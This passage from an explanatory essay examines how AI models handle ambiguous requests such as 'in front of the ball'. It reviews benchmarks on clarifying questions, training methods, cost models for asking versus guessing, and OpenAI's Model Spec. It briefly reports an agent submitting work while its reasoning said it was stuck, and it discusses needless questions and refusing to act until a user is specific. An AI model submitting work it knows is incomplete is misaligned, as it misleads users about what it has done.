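Even units aren't completely uniform. Britain mixes metric and imperial measurements, so Miao and colleagues left out the questions about distance and room size for Britain. Some Japanese and Korean participants gave room sizes in *jō* and *pyeong*, which no model used. A French traveller using an American oven needs temperatures in Fahrenheit.

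The traveller's case shows that the best clue depends on the question. CAPRI treats a name and a phone number as equal evidence of a user's country, but someone called Wei with a Chicago phone number probably uses Fahrenheit. How a person reads "in front of the ball" may depend more on where they learned to speak than on where they live now. A bilingual person's habits may not fully match either community's, as with the speakers of Indigenous languages who used reflection more if they knew more Spanish.

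Spatial conventions, like units, carry little moral weight. A robot that puts the cup on the far side of the ball because it takes the user to be from Shanghai may be wrong, but it has not judged the user's character. Like norms, spatial conventions have no official standard and vary within each community. Based on the figures from Beller's group, always choosing the near side would be right about 59% of the time across equal numbers of people from the German, American, Chinese and Tongan groups. Guessing the country correctly and choosing that group's majority reading would raise this to about 73%. This gain is much larger than the three points for "moved forward", but the system would still misread more than a quarter of the requests. Whether it should use the inferred community's reading at all is a separate question.

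Mistakes with spatial words are also harder to notice. An American who reads "40 °C" can see that the model has used the wrong unit and convert it. But when a robot reports that the cup is now "in front of the ball", the user can't tell from the phrase which reading the robot used. The scheduling assistant's "forward two days" had the same problem.

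## How often do models point out an ambiguity, and can they be trained to?

Models seldom point out an ambiguity. In logs of real conversations, chatbots asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns. Many models can find an ambiguity when told to look for one, but otherwise they usually answer the same question without mentioning it. Training can make models ask for clarification far more often, though some methods also make them ask more needless questions. Training may help least with readings common only in communities that supplied little of the training data, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

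### How people ask

People stop each other to sort out misunderstandings all the time. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages on five continents. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled trouble with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. Speakers of all 12 languages used the same three basic forms:

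- an open request, such as "Huh?", which doesn't indicate what the problem is
- a restricted request, such as "Who?", which asks about one part of the message
- a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", which proposes a reading for the speaker to confirm

People generally asked the most specific clarifying question they could. They used "Huh?" mainly when noise, overlapping talk or another activity had got in the way. The question and its answer together were on average no longer than the remark they repaired.

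When a listener is unsure which side of the ball the cup should be on, the form of the question matters. Speakers usually respond to "Huh?" by repeating the message, and hearing "in front of the ball" again doesn't help, but they can answer "On the side nearest you?" with just a yes or no.

The figure of 1.4 minutes isn't a target for chatbots, because it includes mishearing, which doesn't arise in typed text, and measures questions per minute, not per ambiguous request. It also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed. Two people with different conventions for "in front of" may both believe they have understood each other, so neither asks. Written conversation may also differ from speech. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, people in online discussions often start to repair a misunderstanding but don't finish.

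### What chat logs show

To usefully point out an ambiguity, a model has to detect that the request has two readings, judge that the difference matters, and choose to mention it instead of just answering. A count of clarifying questions measures only the last step, so a low count doesn't show which step failed.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn in two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI models. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and the users in 6% of theirs. In a third set, where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The paper's conclusion that models ask for clarification a third as often as people do is based on comparing assistants with users.

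The logs differ more clearly in how often users corrected a misunderstanding, which they did in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% of their turns with a human assistant. This suggests that the models had more to clarify, although the tasks also differed. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The labels are approximate, and only seven of the 108 messages used to check them were clarifications.

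Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in the logs. For most of them, a specially trained model had correctly predicted that the user would go on to correct the assistant, clarify something or ask for more. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded to these requests with a suitable question 2.2% of the time. They correctly refrained from asking one on 96% of the remaining requests.

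RIFTS also measures whether models ask for clarification unprompted, and it probably overstates how often they should. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, but a list of common causes would be a reasonable first answer. The models were at least able to ask. When Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction to ask whenever the predictor flagged likely trouble, a small Llama model responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with an average of 23% for the seven models without this help.

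### Noticing without speaking

Researchers have studied ambiguous questions for years. AmbigQA, a collection from 2020, showed that more than half of a set of real search questions had several plausible answers, and in 2024 a test called CLAMBER examined whether models could identify and clarify such questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used 1,000 AmbigQA questions to separate noticing from speaking. They first had ten models answer the questions, then had the same models judge whether each question was ambiguous. Four of the models gave these results:

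| | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The first and third columns support this, but the second weakens it because GPT-4.1 also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Much of its apparent recognition may therefore come from being told to look for ambiguity.

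The third column understates how often the models pointed out an ambiguity, because Su and Cardie counted only clarifying questions and refusals. A response that stated its assumption or answered for both readings would count as an ordinary answer. The task also called for a direct answer. These models are all several generations old, so the rates for current ones may differ.

Models also notice some kinds of ambiguity more easily than others. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave models business scenarios and told them to find exactly three types of ambiguity in each. All the models spotted contradictory facts and imprecise definitions nearly perfectly, but were less reliable with ambiguities of context and wording, which are the kinds that a spatial phrase like "in front of the ball" falls under.

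Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, tested mainly whether models point out an ambiguity, rather than whether they can detect one, because the instructions already described the situation as ambiguous. They wrote 24 questions about social situations, such as whether a supervisor's coldness in two meetings meant anything. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all 24 in March 2025. By Yuan and colleagues' count, nine of the 72 responses (12.5%) kept the uncertainty open.

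Under their strict standard, a response failed if it recommended an action that presupposed one reading, even if it also acknowledged doubt. Such advice appeared in 63 responses, while only 29 settled on a single account of what had happened. In one case, Gemini suggested a gentle conversation with a friend who hadn't repaid a debt. This counted as settling the matter, although a conversation might be sensible whether the friend had forgotten the debt or was avoiding it.

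The count of nine is also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Of the nine responses that gave no such advice, eight came from Claude and one from GPT-4o. But 22 of Claude's 24 responses used cautious language while still favouring one reading, which Yuan and colleagues also count as a failure. At most two of Claude's responses and the one from GPT-4o could therefore have avoided both faults. Only one researcher coded the responses, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both nine and three out of 72 are low.

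### Coding agents that can ask

In programming, researchers can measure more clearly how much a model's failure to ask about an ambiguity harms the result, because they can check whether the finished program works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed much of the detail from 500 descriptions of software problems. A simulated user had the full description and could answer questions. None of the six models asked questions unless the prompt said they could.

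Even with encouragement, most of the models were poor at telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 did this well, with accuracies of 84% and 89%. When the prompt required it to ask questions, Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full descriptions, so it could evidently ask useful questions but didn't by default.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, left the decision to newer models. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five gaps that an agent discovers only as it works. A user might ask for data on "countries in the Middle East", for example, when people disagree about which countries belong on the list. The agent can put questions to a simulated human at any point. The table shows how many gaps the agents closed by asking, how many of their questions were relevant, and how often they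 completed the task within three attempts:

| | Gaps closed | Relevant questions | Success with full information | Success when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 23% | 54% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 59% | 36% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 61% | 54% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 27% | 52% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 36% | 48% | 85% | 5% |
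| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 35% | 26% | 69% | 9% |

The success rates exaggerate the problem, because an agent that resolves three of four gaps still fails the task. The first column is a better measure of asking. HiL-Bench includes only gaps that matter, so it mainly tests whether a model notices a gap and speaks up about it. The models seem to fail at different steps. The GPT models usually carried on with a wrong belief and showed no sign of noticing a gap. Claude often did notice gaps. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

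The newest test, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instructed nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to question a simulated client before writing software. The 100 tasks came from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Its questions therefore closed about 62% of the gap between the first and last of these scores. The results show that current models can ask good questions, but not how often they would ask without being told to.

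### Robots and differences that don't matter

Judging whether a difference matters is the hardest of the three abilities to test, because someone has to decide when a question is justified. *AmbiK* (2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions for robots, with one ambiguous and one clear instruction in each pair. It sorts the ambiguities into preference, common sense and safety, and the type determines whether a good robot should ask. For example, the robot should ask about a preference when it can't know which of two drinks the user wants.

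*CATWAY* (2026), which reuses some of these instructions, shows how debatable such labels are. It leaves out 55 pairs in which the ambiguity was only between interchangeable items, such as bowls of different sizes. Its author, who answered without seeing the labels, would have carried out 45 of the 55 ambiguous instructions without asking and asked about nine. A robot that did the same would have looked overconfident under the original labels.

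*VagueBench* (2026) removed explicit cues from household instructions, such as one to wash a cabbage in the sink and put it on the counter. With the vaguer wording, agents usually kept to the overall task but got details wrong, including where to do things. These results show what happens when agents resolve an ambiguity without mentioning it, but not whether they noticed it.

Designers can also build a robot to ask for clarification. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a robot that, when told "Give me the mug" with several on the table, asks which one the user means. The robot's camera shows every candidate mug, but an image doesn't show that "in front of" has a second reading, so the robot would need that information already.

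### Why ordinary preference training discourages questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models rarely ask clarifying questions because of how preferences are usually collected. Raters compare single replies without seeing what would happen next, so a clarifying question looks incomplete. A direct answer that fits the rater's own reading looks correct, even if it would be wrong for other users. Training on these preferences then makes clarifying questions rarer.

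Suppose ten raters ask an image editor to put a cup in front of a ball. Eight mean the near side of the ball and two mean the far side. A picture with the cup on the near side scores higher than the question "Near side or far side?", because the picture satisfies eight raters and the question satisfies none, since it doesn't produce a picture.

Zhang and colleagues instead have each rater answer the clarifying question and see the model's next reply before judging whether the request succeeded. All ten raters now get the picture they wanted, compared with eight for the direct answer, so asking is rated higher. If all ten had meant the near side, the two would tie. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

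They tested this method on factual questions, with simulated users in place of raters. The scores below reflect both how many of the expected answers a model gave and how many of its answers were correct:

| | Model turns | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single replies | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later turns | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
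| Chooses when to ask, trained on later turns | About 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring later turns raised the results by four to six points over scoring single replies. But both models in this comparison always ask, so it shows that scoring later turns produces better questions, not that scoring single replies stops models from asking.

The gains may also not come mainly from resolving ambiguity. Asking a clarifying question improved Llama 2's score over answering directly by 11.4 points on ambiguous questions and by 12.9 on clear ones. The simulated users were given the intended answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. A real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give such a hint.

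Models that chose when to ask needed fewer turns but gained much less, three to four points over answering directly. Llama 2's choices of when to ask matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than random choices at the same rate (52.1%). Scoring later turns therefore improved its questions much more than its decisions about when to ask them.

### Longer conversations and needless questions

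Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The score for the reply is:

score = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

A judging model rates engagement. In one coding example, a judge of immediate helpfulness gave a higher rating to a reply that guessed what the user wanted, while this score was much higher for a reply that asked. In tests on document writing, the same components worked less well when Wu and colleagues applied them only to the immediate reply, so considering later turns seems to matter.

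They trained a Llama 3.1 model on coding conversations and then tested it on questions about short texts:

| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 53% | 28% |

The number of needless questions depends on how common ambiguity is. If 10 in every 100 requests are ambiguous, the trained model would ask for clarification on about five of those and about 25 of the 90 clear ones. Before training, it would have asked on about two of the ambiguous requests and about nine of the clear ones.

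Extra questions don't always slow the user down, however. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and spent 10.4% less time. These conversations lasted at least eight turns, so the answer to an early question could help in later turns. The result may not apply to a single request, such as placing a cup.

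Developers can also reward good questions directly. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap in the request and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model received a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it closed more gaps and a higher share of its questions were relevant. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The tests used only 30 new tasks in each field, but they suggest that a model can learn to ask more questions without the questions becoming less relevant.

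### Readings that a model doesn't consider

All these methods assume that somebody in the training process holds the other reading. Under Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a question wins only if it leads to the right result for more raters than the best direct answer does. If 80% of raters mean the near side, the question has to work for more than 80% of all raters. If 98% do, the direct answer wins even if only a few raters find the question confusing. If every rater means the near side, the question can never win. A model trained this way would learn to ask about ambiguities that its raters disagree on, but not about readings that only other communities hold.

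The same problem can arise earlier, when a model has to detect the ambiguity. *CIRRA* (2026), a system for household robots, makes this easy to see because it takes its candidate readings from explicit lists of skills and locations. It asks the user a question if an instruction doesn't match exactly one of the robot's skills or leaves the location incomplete. If its designers had defined "in front of" only as the near side, the instruction about the cup would match a single action, and the robot wouldn't ask a Hausa speaker which side they meant.

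Language models have no such list, but a very low probability can have the same effect. Suppose everyone in community A means the near side, 80% of community B means the far side, and a model asks for clarification whenever it gives a second reading a probability of at least 5%. If B supplied 10% of the training examples, the far side gets a probability of 8% and the model asks. At 1%, the probability is only 0.8% and the model does not ask, although most of B's speakers still mean the far side. Recognising B's language would help only if the model had also learned B's convention, and GPT-4o's spatial readings hardly changed with the language of the question.

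No direct test of this argument has turned up, and the indirect evidence is weak. Mor-Lan and colleagues collected lists of models' answers that favoured large countries over small ones, but the lists don't show which ambiguities the models notice. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that people giving deliberately ambiguous clues drew on shared cultural knowledge, while models mostly avoided it. But the references were familiar across the English-speaking world, so under-representation can't explain why the models avoided them. Miao and colleagues showed that models can recognise a user's country and still not use that knowledge, which is a different failure from lacking it.

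The prediction could also be wrong. Su and Cardie's results show that models often label clear questions as ambiguous, and a model might be even less certain in a language it handles poorly. It could then flag more ambiguities in that language, not fewer, though not necessarily the right ones.

A direct test would use phrases whose readings researchers have already measured in several communities, such as "in front of" for objects without a front. Researchers would compare how often a model points out the ambiguity when the less familiar reading belongs to a well-represented community and when it belongs to a poorly represented one. They would also need to ask the model separately to list every reading it can. If it lists "on the far side of" as a reading of "in front of" but never mentions that reading to users, it could learn to mention it, but if it doesn't list that reading, it would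 first need examples from people who use the phrase that way.

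## When should a model ask, and whose reading should it use when it does not?

A model should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would cause, outweighs the inconvenience of the question. If the action is reversible, acting and telling the user which reading the model used is often less trouble than asking. A model that does neither relies on a default reading, and any default serves some users better than others.

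### Ways to show the other reading

Suppose a user asks an image editor to "put the cup in front of the ball, to its right". The editor can bring the ambiguity into the open in several ways:

| Method | With the cup and ball | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Should the cup be on the side nearest the camera or the far side?" | The user has to answer before anything happens |
| Act and state the assumption | "I took 'in front of' to mean the side nearest the camera." | The user has to read it |
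| Answer for each reading | The editor returns a picture for each | It takes longer, and some tasks allow only one result |
| Restate in words with one reading | "The cup is between the camera and the ball, towards the right edge of the picture." | The user has to spot the mismatch |

The three projection conventions put the cup at three different corners, so one question may not be enough. If the user answers "the far side", only the translated convention fits, but if the answer is "the near side", the cup could still go to the right (reflected) or to the left (rotated). No more than 8% of any group in Beller and colleagues' study clearly preferred rotation, so the editor can reasonably choose the right-hand corner and tell the user.

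A robot with one cup can't act on every reading of an ambiguous request, but it can hold the cup over one spot and wait before letting go. The user can then see which reading the robot chose without interpreting any more spatial words.

A restatement has to avoid words that are ambiguous in the same way. "On the near side" fails when the robot and the speaker face each other, because each has a near side. "Between you and the ball" works because "between" doesn't require the ball to have a front. For the manager's meeting with Dana, the assistant could reply "Friday 11 December", which names the day and spells out the month. Nobody can then read the date as 12 November, as an American might read "11/12".

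Unlike asking, stating an assumption or answering for each reading, restating doesn't require a model to identify a second reading. The model only has to describe what it did. An editor that lacked the far-side reading of "in front of" could still report that the cup was between the camera and the ball, and a Hausa speaker who meant the far side would see the mistake. Restating is therefore the best protection when a model misses a reading, although it leaves the user to find the error.

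Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an automatic check from content moderation. A model judges a case against several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. An image editor could similarly reword a request and check whether the cup ends up in a different place. This would catch requests that the model interprets differently depending on the wording, but it would miss a convention that the model always applies, because "before the ball" and "at the front of the ball" would both put the cup in the same corner.

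They also suggest a control that lets users switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". This works well for a question about the meaning of privacy, where users may expect several answers, but someone who doesn't know that "in front of" has a second reading has no reason to use the control.

### What a question costs

Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *q* the cost of a question. A silent guess costs *pC* on average. A question costs *q* whatever the user meant, assuming that the answer settles the matter. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

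*pC* > *q*

Suppose 97% of users hold reading A and 3% hold reading B. A wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, and a question takes half a minute. Guessing A loses the user 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 minutes on average, which is less than the question takes, so the model should guess. It should ask only if the chance of a wrong guess is above 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%.

Now suppose the model acts on reading A and adds a line to say so. Reading the line takes everyone 0.1 minutes, and users who hold B need another minute to correct the model. The average cost is 0.1 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.13 minutes, which is lower than for either of the other options:

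| Cost in minutes | Average | User with reading A | User with reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess A silently | 0.30 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Act on A and state the assumption | 0.13 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

With these values, stating the assumption (0.1 + *p*) has the lowest expected loss when the chance of error, *p*, is between about 1.1% and 40%. A silent guess (10*p*) is better below that range, and a question (0.5) is better above it.

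The measured readings of "in front of the ball" fall within that range. If people understand the phrase as Beller and colleagues' participants used it, the best single guess is wrong for about 10% of the German group, 25% of the American group and 36% of the Chinese and Tongan groups. Stating the assumption would take 0.20, 0.35 and 0.46 minutes on average, less than asking would in each case. For the Chinese and Tongan groups, however, the best guess is the far side. A model that guessed the near side for them would be wrong 64% of the time. Stating that assumption would take 0.74 minutes on average, so asking would be faster.

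The times are invented, and other values would move these limits. The calculation also assumes that everyone with reading B notices the added line. If only half of them do, the other half lose the full 10 minutes and the average rises from 0.13 to about 0.27 minutes. If fewer than 37% notice, a silent guess takes less time on average, because the line wastes more of the majority's time than it saves the minority. The line's wording therefore matters a great deal, as the scheduling assistant's "forward two days" showed.

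### The same people pay every time

An average doesn't show how the lost time is divided among users. Suppose 100 of these users each make ten requests. If the model always guesses A without asking, the three users with reading B lose 100 minutes each and the other 97 lose nothing. If the model always asks, everyone loses five minutes. Guessing loses 300 minutes in total and asking loses 500, so guessing is better under a rule that minimises average lost time. Under the same rule, a system that made the same number of mistakes at random, so that each user lost about three minutes, would be exactly as good.

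Whether the difference matters is a question of fairness. Someone who wants to minimize the largest individual loss would have the model ask, since asking takes half a minute and a user with reading B loses 1.1 minutes when the model states an assumption. Someone who wants the lowest total loss would have it state the assumption. In this example, concern for the minority and concern for efficiency are both reasons not to guess silently.

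Minimising the average time lost conflicts with protecting the minority when the minority is smaller. If only 0.5% of users hold reading B, a silent guess loses 0.05 minutes on average and a stated assumption loses 0.105. A model that minimised the average would never tell these users what it had assumed, and each of them would lose 10 minutes every time.

Asking becomes the better policy when the model remembers the answer and the person uses the phrase often and consistently. Over ten requests with the same phrase, asking once takes half a minute in total, while stating the assumption each time takes an average total of 1.3 minutes.

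The rule also depends on the model's estimate of *p*, which can be badly wrong for a community that contributed little of the training data. In the earlier example, one community mostly means the far side but supplied only 1% of the examples. A model that estimates the chance of error at 0.8% will assume the near side without asking, but for those speakers the true chance is 80% and the average loss is 8 minutes.

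Questions also become less useful when a model asks too many of them. OpenAI (2025) warned in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, that users who are asked to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything automatically. Suppose the model's guess is wrong 10% of the time, and half of the users who are shown a wrong guess approve it without reading. If the model asks, users then lose 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 minute on average, the same as if it guesses silently. Offering a choice such as "near side or far side?" reduces this risk because users can't answer it with "yes". People usually prefer to offer each other a reading to confirm, which is quicker but easier to approve without thinking.

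### Irreversible actions

A user asks a household robot to drill a hole "to the left of the cabinet". The cabinet faces the user, so its own left is on the user's right. If the robot drills first and then states its assumption, the user can't correct a mistake in one minute, because the hole has already been drilled. With the earlier figures, stating the assumption afterwards takes the user 0.1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.4 minutes on average, compared with 0.3 for a silent guess.

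The robot can be right to guess even when it can't undo the action. If the hole takes only 10 minutes to fill and the chance of error is 3%, the rule still favours guessing. Asking takes 0.5 minutes, so it saves time on average once a mistake would take more than 0.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 17 minutes, to fix. If a wrong guess would hit a pipe and cause 100 minutes of work, guessing silently loses 3 minutes on average, guessing and stating the assumption afterwards loses 3.1, and asking loses 0.5.

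The robot could also state its assumption and wait before acting, or make a pencil mark and let the user look at it. The pencil mark makes a mistake reversible, so the user can again correct the robot easily. In a similar example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user asks a model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended response, the model offers to show a list of the newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them.

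Many actions are only partly reversible. The scheduling assistant can move a calendar entry back in a second, but Dana may have turned down another appointment by then. An assistant should therefore tell the user which day it has chosen before it invites anyone else, even if it changes the user's own calendar without asking.

### What OpenAI instructs its models to do

OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommended most of these methods. It said that when a user's intention was unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When the model was acting in the world and the user's goals were unclear, it should minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding might cause. In one example, before booking anything for a business trip to London, the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of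 $4,000, and asks the user to correct any that are wrong.

Under the same document's default for ambiguous instructions, models were to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid unnecessary questions. This is sensible for a request to tidy a folder, since hardly anyone wants to lose the files. It doesn't help with the ball and cup, because reasonable people disagree about where the cup should go.

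OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, says this means understanding what people want instead of following their words literally. That distinction doesn't resolve "in front of the ball", because both placements are literal readings. The model has to find out which one the user intends.

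Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes more specific advice for ambiguous questions. The model should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. In the cup example, an image editor could return several pictures, while a robot would have to ask or pause above the table.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also introduces a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from a user's history or let it override the details of a request. Where possible, it should use the information silently or work it in naturally.

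Using history silently makes sense for a preference such as vegetarian recipes, where the user can see the result and object. It is riskier for a word with several readings, because a user who is told that the cup is "in front of the ball" can't tell that the model made an inference. The model could avoid this problem and keep the conversation natural by describing the cup's location in words that have only one reading.

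OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, so users can explicitly override it and give up some protection against irreversible mistakes. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged that it made no practical difference.

Phrases like "as appropriate" and "as needed" don't specify how uncertain a model should be before it asks. The Spec's examples could clarify this, but Mowshowitz criticises many of the new ones for giving little guidance on hard cases, because several principles already support the same answer. Constantin notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Measured rates of clarification have also been low.

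Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. That emphasis presumably leaves more to the model's judgment about when to ask. Under either approach, the model still needs a default reading for when it decides not to ask.

### Candidates for the default

The obvious candidate is the majority's reading. It produces the fewest mistakes, which is a good reason to choose it if all mistakes are equally serious. It is also predictable because the same words give everyone the same result, so people can learn to work around it. The main objection is the unequal burden described above, but it is also unclear which majority should count. Most people who wrote the training text, most of a product's users and most people in a room with a robot can all hold different readings, and only the last group's reading matters to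 someone in that room.

A model could instead use the reading of the community that the user seems to belong to. For "in front of the ball", correctly guessing the user's country would raise accuracy from about 59% to about 73% across Beller and colleagues' four groups. But this default risks stereotyping users, and it would make the model's behaviour harder for them to predict. If someone from Shanghai mentioned a holiday in Berlin, a robot might start putting cups on the other side of the ball. The model should at least describe the result unambiguously, so that the user can see when the inference was wrong.

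A model can use the locale of its operator, the company that deploys it. The advantage is that an identifiable company chooses the convention and can publish it, test it and answer for it. This works well where people already share a workplace and its habits. A warehouse could decide that "left" always means left as seen from the loading door and teach this to robots and new employees alike. The approach is less suitable for a product with customers in many countries. If a Californian company sets the locale to its own, a user in Lyon who asks for the emergency number will get 911. The default for that question should be the user's current location, which may differ from both the operator's locale and the user's country of origin.

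A model that relies on a user's own past usage doesn't have to guess their nationality. How well this works depends on how consistent people are. Suppose half of all users usually mean the near side and half the far side, and a new user has just corrected the robot to the far side. If people follow their usual reading 92% of the time, the average consistency in Beller and colleagues' American group, the chance that the next request also means the far side is 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%. At the Tongan group's 67%, the chance is only 56%, compared with 50% before the correction.

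Defaulting to the reading that fits a user's history has two practical problems. A new user has no history, so the model needs another default. And a model can easily mistake silence for agreement. If a robot puts a cup in the wrong place and the user moves it without complaining, or never looks at it, the robot may record a success and become more confident in the wrong reading. Only corrections and explicit confirmations are good evidence of what the user meant, and a confirmation is useful only if its words have a single reading.

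A different kind of default encourages people to be specific. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, writing about contract law in 1989, called it a penalty default. Most rules for incomplete contracts supply what the parties would probably have wanted, but a penalty default supplies a term that at least one of them doesn't want, which gives them a reason to state their own. In American sales law, for example, a court will often fill in a reasonable price but won't supply a missing quantity. A robot could likewise refuse to act on "in front of the ball" until the user says which side.

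This penalty default would teach people to say "between me and the ball", which any listener would understand. Contract law can assume that at least one party knows the rule, but someone who has never noticed a second reading of "in front of" would only see a robot that doesn't move. The robot would have to explain what was missing, so it might as well ask. The explanation would also delay everyone, including the 97% for whom a silent guess would have been right. A penalty default makes more sense for professional tools, whose users can learn a fixed vocabulary once and use it every day.

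Choosing a reading at random doesn't make things much fairer. If a model chose A and B equally often, all users would face the same risk of being misread, but the model would misread half of all requests instead of 3%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that image generators could randomise details such as the style of a kitchen or the age of a person in it. Randomising works well there because a user who hasn't specified what kind of kitchen they want may be happy with any kind.

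For spatial requests, a user's own corrections are the best evidence of which reading they intend. If there are none, the local majority's reading is a reasonable starting point, as long as the model describes the result in unambiguous words. This still favours the majority, but everyone else can notice a misreading and correct it.

### The argument against settling on one reading

All these defaults lead to a single reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether a model should seek one for words such as "fair", "harmful" and "qualified". They call it ambiguity collapse when a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out or contest its meaning.

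They describe harm at three levels, starting with the process of deciding. In 2023, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that refer to sex. A committee would have had to argue about whether it counted, and might have learned something about the rule. A yes or no from a model prevents that discussion and moves the power to decide from the district to the model's developer.

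The answer itself can also mislead. A manager who asks a model for the "most qualified" applicant may get a name and a confident explanation. "Qualified" could mean productive, good at leading or good at working in a team. The model has chosen among these meanings without saying so, and the manager may take its ranking as fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this normative smuggling, because a value judgment looks like a neutral description.

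A model's choice of reading has wider effects that build up over time. If social scientists use a model to label posts as "toxic", its interpretation of the word becomes part of the dataset, and later researchers may treat it as the truth. If most models interpret a word in the same way, people may forget that it had other meanings.

A court also settles ambiguities, but it gives reasons under a judge's name and allows appeals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of *Snell*, an insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning, which assumes that the question has one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics doubt that a model can supply the answer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute that there is a single correct one. A better model wouldn't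 help if "landscaping" has several defensible meanings and someone has to justify choosing one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the same view of disagreement between models. In an experiment by He and others (a different group from the one behind the virtual-reality study), several models applied rules that Anthropic had written to guide its models' behaviour. For a rule about what benefits humanity, the models disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. He's group proposed making the rules more precise or standardising how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about such questions too. If all the models agreed, they argue, the choice would still be there but harder to see.

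This is a strong argument about the rule, but the 85% figure is weaker support than it appears. Models' answers can change when researchers reverse the order of the options, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. To show that models disagree in reasonable ways, researchers would have to check that each model keeps its position when the wording changes.

### Forms of pluralism

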